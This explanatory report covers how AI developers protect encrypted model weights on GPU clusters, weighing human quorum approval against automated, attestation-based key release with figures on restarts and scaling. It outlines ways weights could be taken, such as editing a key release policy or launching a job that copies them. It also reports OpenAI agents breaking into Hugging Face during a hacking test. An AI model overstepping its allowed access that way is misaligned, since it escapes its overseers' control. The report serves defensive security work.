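# Human quorum approval and automated key release for model weights on large GPU clusters

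## Why encrypted model weights need both people and automation

Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers therefore encrypt the files that hold the weights and use two mechanisms to control who gets the key. A quorum requires a minimum number of authorised people to approve an action before it goes ahead. Automated key release uses software to check a machine that requests the key, then releases the key without human approval if the machine passes. A large GPU cluster contains thousands of machines built around graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. These machines need keys often and at all hours, so it is hard for people to approve every request. Relying on software alone is risky, because one key in the wrong hands can expose the whole model.

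### Why developers encrypt the weights, and why they must decrypt them

The research organisation RAND (2024) focused its study of AI theft on model weights because they hold the results of nearly all the expensive work of training in one set of files. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, but still needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments.

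Weights are also easier to protect than most of an AI company's knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that research know-how is held in code, documents and people's memories, and that some of it can leak in a short conversation. Weights, by contrast, are files, and RAND's earlier study put frontier models in the terabytes. Their size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent.

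Encryption makes a stolen file useless to a thief who lacks the key. Central key management also gives a company a single place to enforce and audit access, according to Google's account of how it encrypts stored customer data. A developer can keep encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage with weaker protection than the machines that run the model, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). But an attacker can take the encrypted files now and hold them until the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

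All of this applies to weights at rest. Running a model means multiplying the user's input by the weights, and the processor needs their actual values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, would remove that need, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet usable at the speed and scale of AI inference (running a trained model to get answers). Training also needs the actual values, and it writes new ones back at each step. So every use of the model puts the weights in some machine's memory unencrypted, and that machine must first obtain the key.

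### One key, from storage to GPU

Suppose a developer has finished training a model and wants a new server to run it. Software generates a random key, called the data key, and encrypts the weight files with it. The data key is now as sensitive as the weights were, so it needs protection too. The key service stores keys and decides whether to hand one to a requester. It encrypts the data key under another key, called the root key, and the developer keeps the encrypted data key next to the encrypted files.

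Engineers call this envelope encryption. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, explains in its documentation that more layers can be added, but one key at the top has to stay in plaintext so that everything beneath it can be decrypted. With 256-bit keys, a developer has to guard only 32 bytes instead of terabytes, and those bytes never need to leave the key service.

The new server copies the encrypted files and the encrypted data key but cannot read either. It then starts the inference program inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. An administrator with full control of the server's operating system can shut the program down but cannot see the weights inside it. As the program starts, the machine takes a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the software and configuration it started. Adding a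 line of code that writes the weights to disk would change the measurement.

In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a statement of these measurements and the machine's identity, which another computer can check remotely. This lets a server in a rented data centre show a key service on another continent which program it is running.

The key service compares the attestation with its release policy, the rules it uses to decide automatically which attested machines get which key. A policy might allow only machines running version 12 of the inference program to receive this model's data key. If the request meets the policy, the service performs a key release, in which it decrypts the data key with the root key and returns it in a form that only that server's protected memory can open. The design in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, meant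 for models that run on servers the model's owner does not control, also delivers the key only after the machine passes attestation.

The weights still have to reach the GPU, which has its own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to get them there when the GPU has its own trusted execution environment:

- The protected program on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the transfer, and the GPU decrypts them in its private memory.
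- The GPU itself attests to the key service and receives the data key, so the main processor only passes along data that it cannot read.

Working systems have more keys and layers than this. Google's storage systems give every chunk of data its own data key, so one leaked key exposes only one chunk (the account covers customer content in general, not model weights specifically). Chunks can be several gigabytes. At four gigabytes each, a two-terabyte model would have 500 data keys. A central service called Keystore holds the keys that encrypt the data keys. Another key encrypts those, and a topmost key encrypts that one. The topmost key exists only in the memory of a limited number of specially secured machines, apart from backups on hardware devices in physical safes.

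Only a few Google employees can open the safes that hold the top-level key, and they would need to only if every machine that distributes it in a region failed at once. Software handles ordinary requests for the keys below it without their involvement. Keystore checks that the requesting service is authorized to use a key, returns the data key and logs the operation. Google runs thousands of copies of Keystore to keep responses fast.

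### Two threats that pull in opposite directions

That division of labour is fast, but attackers can exploit it. Software applies a release policy exactly as written, so it will release the key to anyone who can meet the policy's terms or change them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, edits the policy to gain decryption rights, and decrypts the weights. This works without breaking the encryption or causing the key service to malfunction. They conclude that anyone who can edit the policy can technically decrypt the weights.

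The administrator could equally have done this himself. Security engineers tend to treat a dishonest employee and a stolen account as one problem, because a key service receives the same valid login in either case. The experts RAND consulted broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The second of RAND's five security levels leaves insiders out of the threat model, and RAND warns that they are then one of the biggest risks to the system. Defences against them begin at the third level.

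The usual remedy is a quorum, which requires any k of n named people to approve a change to the release policy. Under a three-of-five rule, for example, a change can still go through when two of the five officers are on holiday. When k is two, the arrangement is called dual authorization, or two-person control. One engineer might propose a change, which takes effect only when a second confirms it. An attacker who could previously succeed with one account now needs k of them. This helps only if the accounts are separate in practice, and an administrator who can reset colleagues' passwords may control several.

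Requiring a quorum to approve every key release would stop the cluster. RAND lists high online availability among its basic assumptions about frontier models, since developers mostly offer them through an interface that customers call at any hour. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said that its models must be reachable online to be useful, both for research and for products such as ChatGPT.

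A released data key is normally held in a machine's memory, so a server that crashes and restarts overnight has to request it again. Each machine added to meet demand also has to request the key. When one model is trained across many machines, a single machine waiting for its key can hold up the others. Google says low latency and high availability are critical at every level of its own key hierarchy, and a person who has to wake up, log in and read a request can't provide either.

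Requiring an officer to approve every request is slow, and it also adds little to what the software has already checked. If a thousand requests differ only in the machine's serial number, the officer has no basis for approving some and refusing others.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a partial solution called controlled availability. The developer keeps the key service offline and connects it, manually or automatically, only when a system needs to decrypt the weights. If a person makes the connection, that one action covers every key release until someone disconnects the service. This suits a model that a few machines load occasionally. A public service whose machines start and stop all day would need the key service online almost constantly, so one human action would cover releases long after it was taken.

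### The human path and the machine path

A developer can ease much of the conflict by separating two kinds of request. On the human path, an employee asks to see or copy the weights. For example, a researcher might want a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) moved to another cluster. On the machine path, a job requests the data key it needs to run. Google (2019) made this distinction for user data, separating access by staff in the course of their role, such as user support, from programmatic access by a service.

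People can handle requests on the human path because there are few of them, each comes with a reason, an approver can question the requester, and a delay of some hours rarely does harm. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* describes AccessManager, an in-house tool through which OpenAI gives researchers and developers temporary access limited to what they need. An AI company can also keep these requests few. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free read access to all of them, so staff can work through interfaces that resist copying. It also lists multiparty authorization among the controls on sensitive interactions.

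Automation handles key requests from machines well, because the requests are numerous and cannot wait, and there is nobody to question. But requiring a quorum for people and attestation for machines is not enough by itself.

The two paths are connected, however, because employees start the jobs that receive keys automatically. Suppose a developer requires three approvals before anyone may copy the weights, but lets any engineer launch a job that receives the data key. An engineer could then copy the weights without approval by writing a job that loads the model and sends the weights somewhere else, because the key service would treat that job like any other.

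Attestation does not close this gap, because it shows that a machine runs a particular program but not that the program is harmless or that anyone should have started it. Verified software can still have flaws, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the things its design does not cover. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that the program in the trusted execution environment do nothing with the weights beyond what inference needs. A measurement cannot establish that, so somebody has to read the code.

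The hard question in these systems is who authorises the machine path. Each automatic release depends on earlier human decisions, because someone approved the program and someone wrote the policy that permits its measurement. If one person can make those decisions alone, that person can obtain the weights, whatever quorum the human path requires.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* gives the most detailed account of one company's answer. Borg is the system that runs Google's jobs, hundreds of thousands of them, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Google's stated aim is that no employee acting alone can reach user data, directly or indirectly, without proper authorisation, and "indirectly" covers the engineer with the malicious job. The controls work in sequence:

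1. At least one engineer other than the author reviews a change to the code.
2. A locked-down build system compiles the code and signs a record of which sources went into the result.
3. When someone submits a job, Borg checks the program and its configuration against a policy for that service. Only if they pass does the job receive the cryptographic credentials with which it can reach data. The check applies even to an employee who is otherwise entitled to start the job.
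4. A change to the policy is itself a code change, and a second person has to review that too.

People decide on the code and rules ahead of time, and software applies their decision each time a job starts, so nobody has to be available at that moment. Borg's check is not a key service, and Google is describing its own system, so the account is better evidence that a large company can run such a scheme at scale than of how well the scheme resists a determined insider.

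How far the answer carries over to AI depends on how often the code changes. It should carry over well to inference, because Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that the program that loads and runs a model can be generic, serve many different models and seldom need changing. A developer could then have several people read each version. This is harder for training and research code, which researchers may rewrite many times in a week, and some of which needs the weights of the newest models. Google lists iterative development of machine learning code among the few cases that are poorly suited to human review before deployment. It says it has alternative controls to compensate but does not describe them.

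## What standards and developers require of people and machines

Published security requirements often deal with approval in a sentence or two, and a company can satisfy the sentence while one engineer remains able to take the weights. Suppose a policy requires two people to approve access to model weights. How much protection that gives depends on three things:

- **The path it covers.** A rule about employees who want to open the weight files governs the human path. It does nothing about the engineer in the previous section who copies the weights by way of a job.
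- **Who counts as an approver.** It could be any colleague, a member of the security team or a specially vetted custodian. If the requester counts as one of the two, the rule adds only one other person.
- **The action they approve.** Two people might approve an hour's access to a file, a copy of the whole model for a new data centre, or a change to the code that reads the weights. Each of these permits a very different set of key releases afterwards.

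### When an employee asks for the weights

Anthropic described its own rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers below the level of a targeted state operation from stealing weights. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key (a small device that proves the employee's identity), state a justification, and get authorization from a second party at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

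An attacker who steals a password still needs the device and a second person's approval. Because permissions expire, a forgotten one doesn't stay open for months. Anthropic says the purpose is to make it less likely that a single compromised user account exposes the weights.

The rule applies to "any employee needing access to model weights", so it covers human access. The description does not explain how a training job or an inference server gets its key. Anthropic calls the second party's role peer review but does not specify whether the peer may be on the requester's own team.

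Anthropic's requirements for outside partners that host its models come closer to addressing automated key release. These partners must have "access approval controls for model deployments", among other protections. Deploying a model means starting machines that need its key, so one approval could cover many key releases. Anthropic does not state who gives the approval or how many machines it covers.

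The ASL-3 standard also excludes the risk from insiders against whom two-party control might seem strongest. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which defined the standard, distinguishes "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process model weights, from "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic puts the risk from sophisticated insiders out of scope, although those who can request time-limited access are the people who use two-party control.

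A second approver would still hinder a dishonest researcher, but Anthropic did not claim that its ASL-3 protections as a whole would stop one. ASL-3 is therefore better evidence of a defence against stolen accounts. The definition of who is out of scope depends on a person's access to systems, not their employer. Read literally, it could also put a cloud provider's technicians out of scope if they can log in to the machines.

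When Anthropic announced the standard, it listed defences against more sophisticated insiders as one of the areas it meant to improve. The full report adds "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had exceptions at the time, but it does not say which. Anthropic also reserved the right to change the measures, or to turn them off for a model that proved not to need them. The description therefore dates from May 2025 and may not match the company's present system.

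### How the required approval grows with the threat

A year before that, RAND had set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers it should be able to stop. (Despite the similar name, ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale.) RAND drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and offered the levels as benchmarks, not as a standard for compliance. Each level includes everything below it. On keys and approval, they ask for the following:

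- **SL1, against amateurs.** The developer encrypts the weights on a best-effort basis, limits access to relevant groups of employees and logs each access. Nobody has to approve a particular request.
- **SL2, against professional but opportunistic attackers.** All keys go into a key management system. Staff use a hardware security key to reach the weights, or any code that can reach them, and must use it again after a short interval such as 60 seconds. One person can still act alone.
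- **SL3, against crime syndicates and insiders.** Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each act of copying the full weights. At least two people approve every update to sensitive code, and nobody keeps permanent access.
- **SL4, against most operations by leading state-backed groups.** A change to the code through which people and programs reach the weights waits at least 24 hours between proposal and approval, so that others can see it and block it. The weights are decrypted only inside trusted execution environments that run audited, signed code.
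- **SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states.** Nobody works on the system alone, however senior. Keys are irrecoverable, so a developer who loses one loses the data.

RAND first recommends approval by several people at SL3, where it applies to fairly rare acts. Only 20 people would be allowed to copy the weights. RAND treats access to the weights separately from using them for inference, so an ordinary customer query needs no approval.

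Starting another inference server is harder to classify. RAND gives "duplicating a production model" as an example of copying that needs approval, and every new server that loads the model holds another copy in memory. If each of these copies needs approval, a service that adds servers at busy hours would need executives on call all day. RAND allows one approval to cover a number of copies fixed in advance, which would make this workable, but it does not say how large that number may be.

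At SL4, RAND asks that the key to the weights be generated inside the trusted execution environment and stored only there. Taken literally, this rules out a central service that sends one data key to thousands of machines. Each environment would need its own key and encrypted copy of the weights, and RAND does not explain how a large cluster would manage them.

For models in production at SL5, RAND prefers tamper-proof devices modelled on hardware security modules, which use cryptographic keys internally without revealing them. Such a device would hold the weights and process requests for inference or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but it could never output the weights. The quorum would therefore no longer approve weight extraction for these models, since even a unanimous vote could not make the device release the weights. RAND knew of no working device of this kind in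 2024 and judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The experts agreed much less about these upper levels, which have the strictest approval rules, than about SL1 and SL2. Some told RAND that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorized access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### Which operations need two people

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and government, is trying to turn RAND's top security level into something a developer could build by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a first draft in March, is a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for an organisation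 to fill in.

One of these, AC-3(2), requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for the commands or actions it chooses. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder, and warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in urgent situations. Thiergart and colleagues add that the chosen actions should centre on "covered models", which the developer designates, and on the cryptographic keys that protect them.

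Thiergart and colleagues are stricter about the approver, requiring at least one of the two people for operations on weights to be a custodian from the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. The developer would interview custodians and their references, rescreen the custodians every 13 months and intensively monitor their work on these systems. Anthropic does not require comparable vetting for its "second party", nor does RAND for its senior executive. But the other approver need not be a custodian, and Thiergart and colleagues concede in their draft that private companies can vet people only to a limited depth.

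A developer may enforce the rule through split knowledge, where each person holds part of a secret and neither part works alone, or through an approval workflow, where software does not act until two people have agreed. Thiergart and colleagues accept both. However, an administrator who controls the workflow software may be able to skip the second approval, while under split knowledge the administrator would still lack the other part of the secret.

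The developer decides how often the two people must act. Thiergart and colleagues fill in many of NIST's other blanks, including the 13 months for screening and a yearly review of access agreements, but leave the one in AC-3(2) empty. One company might require two people to approve each training run. Another might require them only when it creates the root key, and let software handle every later key release. Both could claim dual authorization over the keys that protect their models, but the first would require hundreds of times as many human decisions.

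The draft is partial and covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips, so a later version may set the values. It describes a network with no outside connections, meant for training and for a company's internal use of its models. A developer with a public service can borrow ideas from it for the machines that answer customers, but cannot adopt the design as it stands.

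### When people approve the code instead

The same draft's rules on software apply more directly to the machine path. Thiergart and colleagues place every system that handles the weights of a covered model inside a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network within a single facility. This covers systems for training, inference and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. An enclave runs only programs that the developer has tested and signed. A signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a machine check that a program is approved and unaltered. The AI chips also check signatures, including those on the small routines that make up a larger workload.

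If a researcher changes even one line of a training program, the new version cannot run in the enclave until it has been tested and signed. After that, a thousand machines can start it at any hour, or restart it after a crash, without involving anyone. As in Google's Borg system, people approve the software once, and their approval covers every job that uses it.

Thiergart and colleagues handle part of the difficulty with research code by moving quick experiments out of the enclaves. In the wider network, code may run in confined environments without full human review, even if an AI model wrote it, but it gets no direct access to covered weights. Inside an enclave, they prohibit interactive coding, in which a researcher types commands and sees the results at once. This will hinder interpretability researchers, who often need to look at the weights and try things.

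Reviewers can still miss harmful code that looks safe. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight when given its position, which a program could call repeatedly to obtain the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues warn that individually authorised operations from several programs can also combine to leak data, and they report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this. Their proposed remedies include making the chip's built-in software accept operations only in an approved order, and merging small operations into larger ones that reviewers can check as a whole.

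The draft does not list signing as an action that needs two people. Unless the developer adds it under AC-3(2), a single engineer with the signing key could decide what runs alongside the weights. RAND's SL3 rule would close this gap because it requires two approvers for sensitive code and forbids bypassing them, for example through an option to force a change. RAND's definition of a sensitive interaction also includes configuration files that affect security, which would presumably cover a key service's release policy. A designer who follows the draft should probably adopt this older rule too.

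Anthropic's measures on code are looser, at least as published. It requires signatures on all changes to the relevant code, a designated team for each critical part, and additional reviews for some changes, though it does not specify which. It also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. Anthropic blocks unapproved programs on its employees' devices, but that control protects staff laptops from malware and does not restrict the machines that hold the weights to running only signed code.

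### A model that misbehaves inside an approved job

Signed code can load a model that then does something nobody approved. Something similar happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Security* page lists an August post about the incident and a September post about safeguards for its Astra model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers isolated environments during research, close monitoring of models in internal use, and protections against misuse after release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools, because the incident showed that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models.

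These safeguards restrict what a model does while it runs, after the key service has released the key. They don't determine who may start a job that loads the weights. They complement approval of human access, for which OpenAI has its AccessManager tool to manage temporary permissions. An agent inside a properly approved job can use whatever access the job has without making a new request that a second person could refuse. Thiergart and colleagues count such models as a distinct kind of insider threat, but leave specific defences to a later version.

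The table compares the requirements that do call for approval.

| Source | Path covered | Action approved | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, two-party control | Human | An employee's access to the weights for a limited time | How jobs get keys; who may be the second party; how long access lasts |
| Anthropic, demands on partners | Machine, in part | Deployment of a model | Who approves; how many machines one approval covers |
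| RAND, SL3 | Human, and machine through code | Each act of copying the full weights; each update to sensitive code | Whether a new inference server counts as a copy; how many copies one approval may permit |
| RAND, SL4 | Machine, through code | Changes to the code that reaches the weights, after 24 hours | How a large cluster works if keys never leave the environment that made them |
| Thiergart and colleagues, AC-3(2) | Whichever the developer chooses | Operations on covered models and their keys | Which operations; how often |
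| Thiergart and colleagues, code rules | Machine | Release of tested and signed software | Whether one person can sign alone |

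## Counting key requests against the time people take to answer

The published standards mostly leave developers to decide how often people must approve something. To decide sensibly, a developer has to estimate how many key releases the cluster makes in a day and how long a machine can wait for each one. The count is a sum over everything that makes machines ask:

releases per day = sum over causes of (events per day × machines that ask per event × data keys per machine)

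The examples below assume one data key per machine. A developer who encrypts each chunk of the weights under its own key, as Google does with stored data, has to multiply the number of key requests by the number of chunks each machine loads.

| Cause | Machines that ask | What waits for the key |
|---|---|---|
| Job start | Every machine in the job | The job, though staff can often plan the start ahead |
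| Restart after a fault | Every machine, or only those that lost the key | The whole training job |
| Machine replacement | The new machine | The whole job, unless a spare has already taken over |
| Scale-out (adding inference machines) | Each added machine | Customers |
| Software update | Every machine that gets the new version | Little, if an inference fleet updates a few machines at a time; otherwise the whole job |
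| Reboot | The machine that rebooted and lost its memory | The job that was using it |

Job starts alone can be too frequent for people to approve each one. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, counted 778,135 training jobs on the company's platform in three months. That is about 8,500 a day, or one every ten seconds. Many of those jobs probably never handle weights worth stealing, so a developer should count only the ones that do.

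### How often training jobs restart

The most detailed public count is still the one in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training, on 16,384 GPUs according to Wan and colleagues. Planned maintenance and operators' own changes caused 47, and about 78% of the other 419 came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, so requiring human approval for every restart would have added a manual step to more than 460 recoveries that ran without significant manual help.

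Newer reports cover both smaller and much larger clusters. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs they put the figure at one failure every 18 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 63 machines. Wan and colleagues give incident counts for two ByteDance jobs on 1,200 machines, one lasting three months and the other one month. Dividing each count by the number of machines makes them comparable (assuming eight GPUs per machine where the source gives only GPUs):

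| Source | Machines | Interruptions per day | Per 1,000 machines per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Detection to Recovery* | 63 | 0.3 | 4.9 |
| Wan and colleagues, three-month job | 1,200 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Wan and colleagues, one-month job | 1,200 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 2,048 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 32,000 GPUs | 4,000 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Salpekar and colleagues, 100,000 GPUs | 12,500 | 80 | 6.4 |

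The sources define an interruption slightly differently, so the last column is only a planning range of roughly two to six per 1,000 machines a day. The rate can be much higher. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job on 1,024 GPUs, or about 24 per 1,000 machines a day. New hardware also tends to fail less often over time. In *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on an early generation of accelerators, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours in March to 80 hours in July.

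Failure rates are most uncertain for the largest clusters. *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, while Meta's figure is one every 18 minutes. Either rate means dozens of restarts a day.

### A training cluster of 2,048 machines

A cluster the size of Llama 3's has 2,048 machines with eight GPUs each. If it has the same 8.6 restarts a day and every machine requests the key at each restart, the key service makes about 17,700 releases a day. The service receives no requests for hours, then 2,048 almost at once.

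If people must approve each restart, and one approval covers all 2,048 machines and takes 15 minutes, the cluster stands idle for about 2.2 hours a day. That is 9% of its time, or about 35,000 GPU-hours a day. Meta kept the Llama 3 job training productively more than 90% of the time, so the wait could roughly double the time lost.

This estimate assumes that the wait comes on top of the rest of the recovery. If the system asks the approvers as soon as it detects the fault, they can answer while software finds the broken machine and a replacement. With a ten-minute recovery, a 15-minute approval would then add only five minutes, and the loss would fall to 3%. A ten-minute recovery is realistic because the average in *SIGMA* fell from 2.5 hours to about ten minutes after its developers automated fault detection and repair.

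The number of key requests depends most on whether machines keep the key across a restart. A training program can crash and restart without the machine rebooting, so if a separate protected program on the machine holds the key, the new process can get it locally. Only replacement machines then have to request it from the key service. When ByteDance cannot quickly tell which machine is faulty, it removes a whole group, eight machines at a time in its 9,600-GPU jobs, although usually only one or two are broken. If each restart replaces eight machines, the example cluster needs about 70 key releases a day instead of 17,700.

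Keeping the key reduces the waiting time much less, because the 2,040 machines that have the key still wait for the eight that don't. Spare machines that already hold the key would remove that wait. Wan and colleagues found that four spares were enough for 99% of failures in a job on 1,024 machines, and their system replaces used spares in the background. A person could therefore take an hour to approve a new spare's request without stopping the job. The drawback is that a few machines would sit idle with access to the weights.

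Some restarts should trigger a new key request even if that raises the count. Changes to code or data caused 17.3% of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month sample. ByteDance applies these changes in place, which takes 46 to 65 seconds, compared with 454 to 768 seconds to stop the job and schedule it again. If the machine keeps its key through the change, the new code gets the weights without being checked by the key service. A developer who updates in place therefore has to make the machine drop its key, or check the new code locally, whenever the code changes.

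Other restarts require a new key request because a reboot normally clears the key from memory. Host maintenance, kernel faults and system reboots together account for 119 of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues list for 32,000 GPUs.

Approval delays matter much more at 100,000 GPUs, where failures come about 18 minutes apart on average. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting the whole job took up to ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes of training between failures, or 44% of the time. Waiting eight minutes for approval would use up all of that training time. This estimate is crude, because some gaps between failures are much longer than 18 minutes. If every machine requested its key again after each failure, the key service would make about a million releases a day.

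Meta split the job into 10 to 20 replicas, each a full copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs, so that a fault stops only one replica. Productive time rose to 80%. A 15-minute approval would idle one replica instead of the whole cluster, reducing capacity by 4% to 8%. But approvers would still get 80 requests a day, one every 18 minutes around the clock.

In the same design, a recovering replica copies the current weights directly from healthy machines, so its machines may receive them without requesting the key to the stored files. Unless the developer controls that transfer separately, counting requests in the key service's log will miss some of the machines that hold the model.

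### The chance that enough approvers answer

Fifteen minutes was a guess about people. A developer can replace it with a calculation. If each of n approvers answers within the time allowed with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k answer is

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With five approvers and p = 0.6, at least two answer in 91% of cases and at least three in 68%. Over 466 restarts, a two-of-five rule would miss the deadline about 41 times and a three-of-five rule about 148 times. The 0.6 is an assumption, since none of these cluster reports include data on how fast approvers respond. A developer can measure p by paging the approvers at random hours for a few weeks.

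The average wait depends on how answer times are distributed. Suppose that 60% of approvers answer within 15 minutes, and that an approver who has not yet answered has the same chance of answering in each minute. The second answer then arrives after about 7 minutes on average and the third after about 13. The example cluster would wait 1.1 hours a day if two answers are required and 1.8 hours if three are, so the flat 15-minute estimate was a little pessimistic.

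In theory, adding approvers makes a quorum easier to reach. Increasing the group from five people to eight raises the chance of reaching a quorum of two above 99%, while a quorum of three needs eleven people to pass that level. But each extra approver adds an account that an attacker could steal. With a quorum of two, going from five approvers to eight increases the number of pairs who could approve a release from 10 to 28.

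The formula overestimates how often enough approvers answer because it assumes they are independent, while colleagues in one city sleep at the same time. Suppose each answers with probability 0.8 for 16 hours of the day and 0.2 for the other eight, which still averages 0.6. At least two of the five then answer in 75% of cases overall, not the 91% the formula gives, and in only 26% at night. Machines fail at the same rate overnight, so nearly three of the day's 8.6 restarts fall in those eight hours, and about two of them miss the deadline.

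Shared meetings have the same effect on a smaller scale, especially if the approvers all belong to one security team. In the extreme case, all five are either reachable or unreachable together, so the chance of reaching a quorum is 60% whatever its size, and adding a sixth person from the same meeting doesn't raise it. Choosing approvers from different time zones and teams brings the real chance closer to the formula's result. A developer should also calculate the chance separately for each hour of the day, because an average hides how much lower it is at night.

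### An inference fleet that grows fivefold in ten minutes

A public service that runs on 200 machines might need 1,000 ten minutes later. The key service would then have to make 800 releases, or 80 a minute. Software can handle that rate easily, but it is too fast for people to read each request.

The time available is also shorter than ten minutes, because each machine has to load the model after it gets the key. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds at around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. *Cap-and-Track* (Novotny, Szeto and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from production, with medians of 136 and 159 seconds for two models at Meta. Memory protection adds to the delay. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025)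 found that latency on a single GPU that repeatedly swapped models was 20–30% lower with the protection turned off.

For a model that takes five minutes to start, the last of the 800 machines must have its key within that time. A machine can copy the encrypted files while it waits, but it cannot load usable weights onto the GPU without the key. Even a single approval for the whole group would usually come too late, since getting two of five approvals takes seven minutes on average under the assumptions above.

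When weights load faster, waiting for a person to answer takes up a larger share of the delay. Part of the start-up time does not depend on the model's size. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used inference program, took about 20 seconds to start a three-billion-parameter model, and that weight loading was the part that grew in proportion to size. Yuan and colleagues made start-up as much as 7.2 times faster by running steps in parallel and reading the weights in larger blocks. *DeepServe* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Huawei Cloud platform that keeps prepared machines in reserve, preloads models into their main memory, and can start up to 64 instances in parallel within seconds. If the preloaded weights are already decrypted, the key was released earlier, when there was less time pressure and a person could have approved the request.

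So once the surge has begun, it is too late to ask people to approve new machines, whether one at a time or as a group. They must have approved the growth beforehand, and how much one such approval should cover is a separate choice. Keeping 800 loaded machines ready would avoid the late requests but would be very expensive. In public traces of inference traffic, Kabakibo and colleagues found peaks between 2 and 20 times the average.

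Some inference services avoid this problem. Novotny and colleagues describe Meta's system for analysing posts and live video, where no user waits for an answer and excess work sits in a queue. Load in the busiest hour was four times the average. Serving one model's requests immediately would have taken at least 99 GPUs, compared with 25 for the average load. Engineers instead resized the fleet occasionally, and two of those changes took 27 and 13 minutes, not counting review. A quorum could approve each such change without anyone noticing the delay.

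Inference machines also break rarely enough for people to approve the key release for each replacement. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM. If those rates are for whole machines, a fleet of 1,000 needs one or two replacements a day, and the other machines can usually carry the load while a replacement waits for approval.

### Jobs that AI agents start

AI agents now submit a large share of the jobs on at least one cluster. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, studied a Harvard cluster with about 2,000 GPUs in July 2026. Only 19.5% of users ran coding agents, but those users accounted for 55.8% of job submissions and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The agents kept working through nights and weekends, when approvers are hardest to reach.

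Zheng and colleagues report shares over less than four weeks, not growth over time, so their data don't show that agents have raised the number of key requests. People who adopt agents may also have been heavy users already. The study did not measure key requests, and most jobs on an academic cluster probably load no secret weights.

The pattern of work would still make human approval awkward. Nearly a third of agent-submitted jobs finished within one minute, against 9.3% of those from other users, so an approval would often take longer than the job. Agents also cancelled 10.3% of their jobs, usually to revise and resubmit them. A single project can also submit many jobs. In *Athanor* (2026), a system in which agents do post-training research (further training of an existing model), one campaign ran 500 jobs in four days. GPUs sat idle waiting for the agent for less than 1% of the campaign's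 GPU-hours. If each of those 500 jobs had needed a fresh approval, two people would have had to answer a request about every 12 minutes, day and night.

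## Choosing what one approval covers

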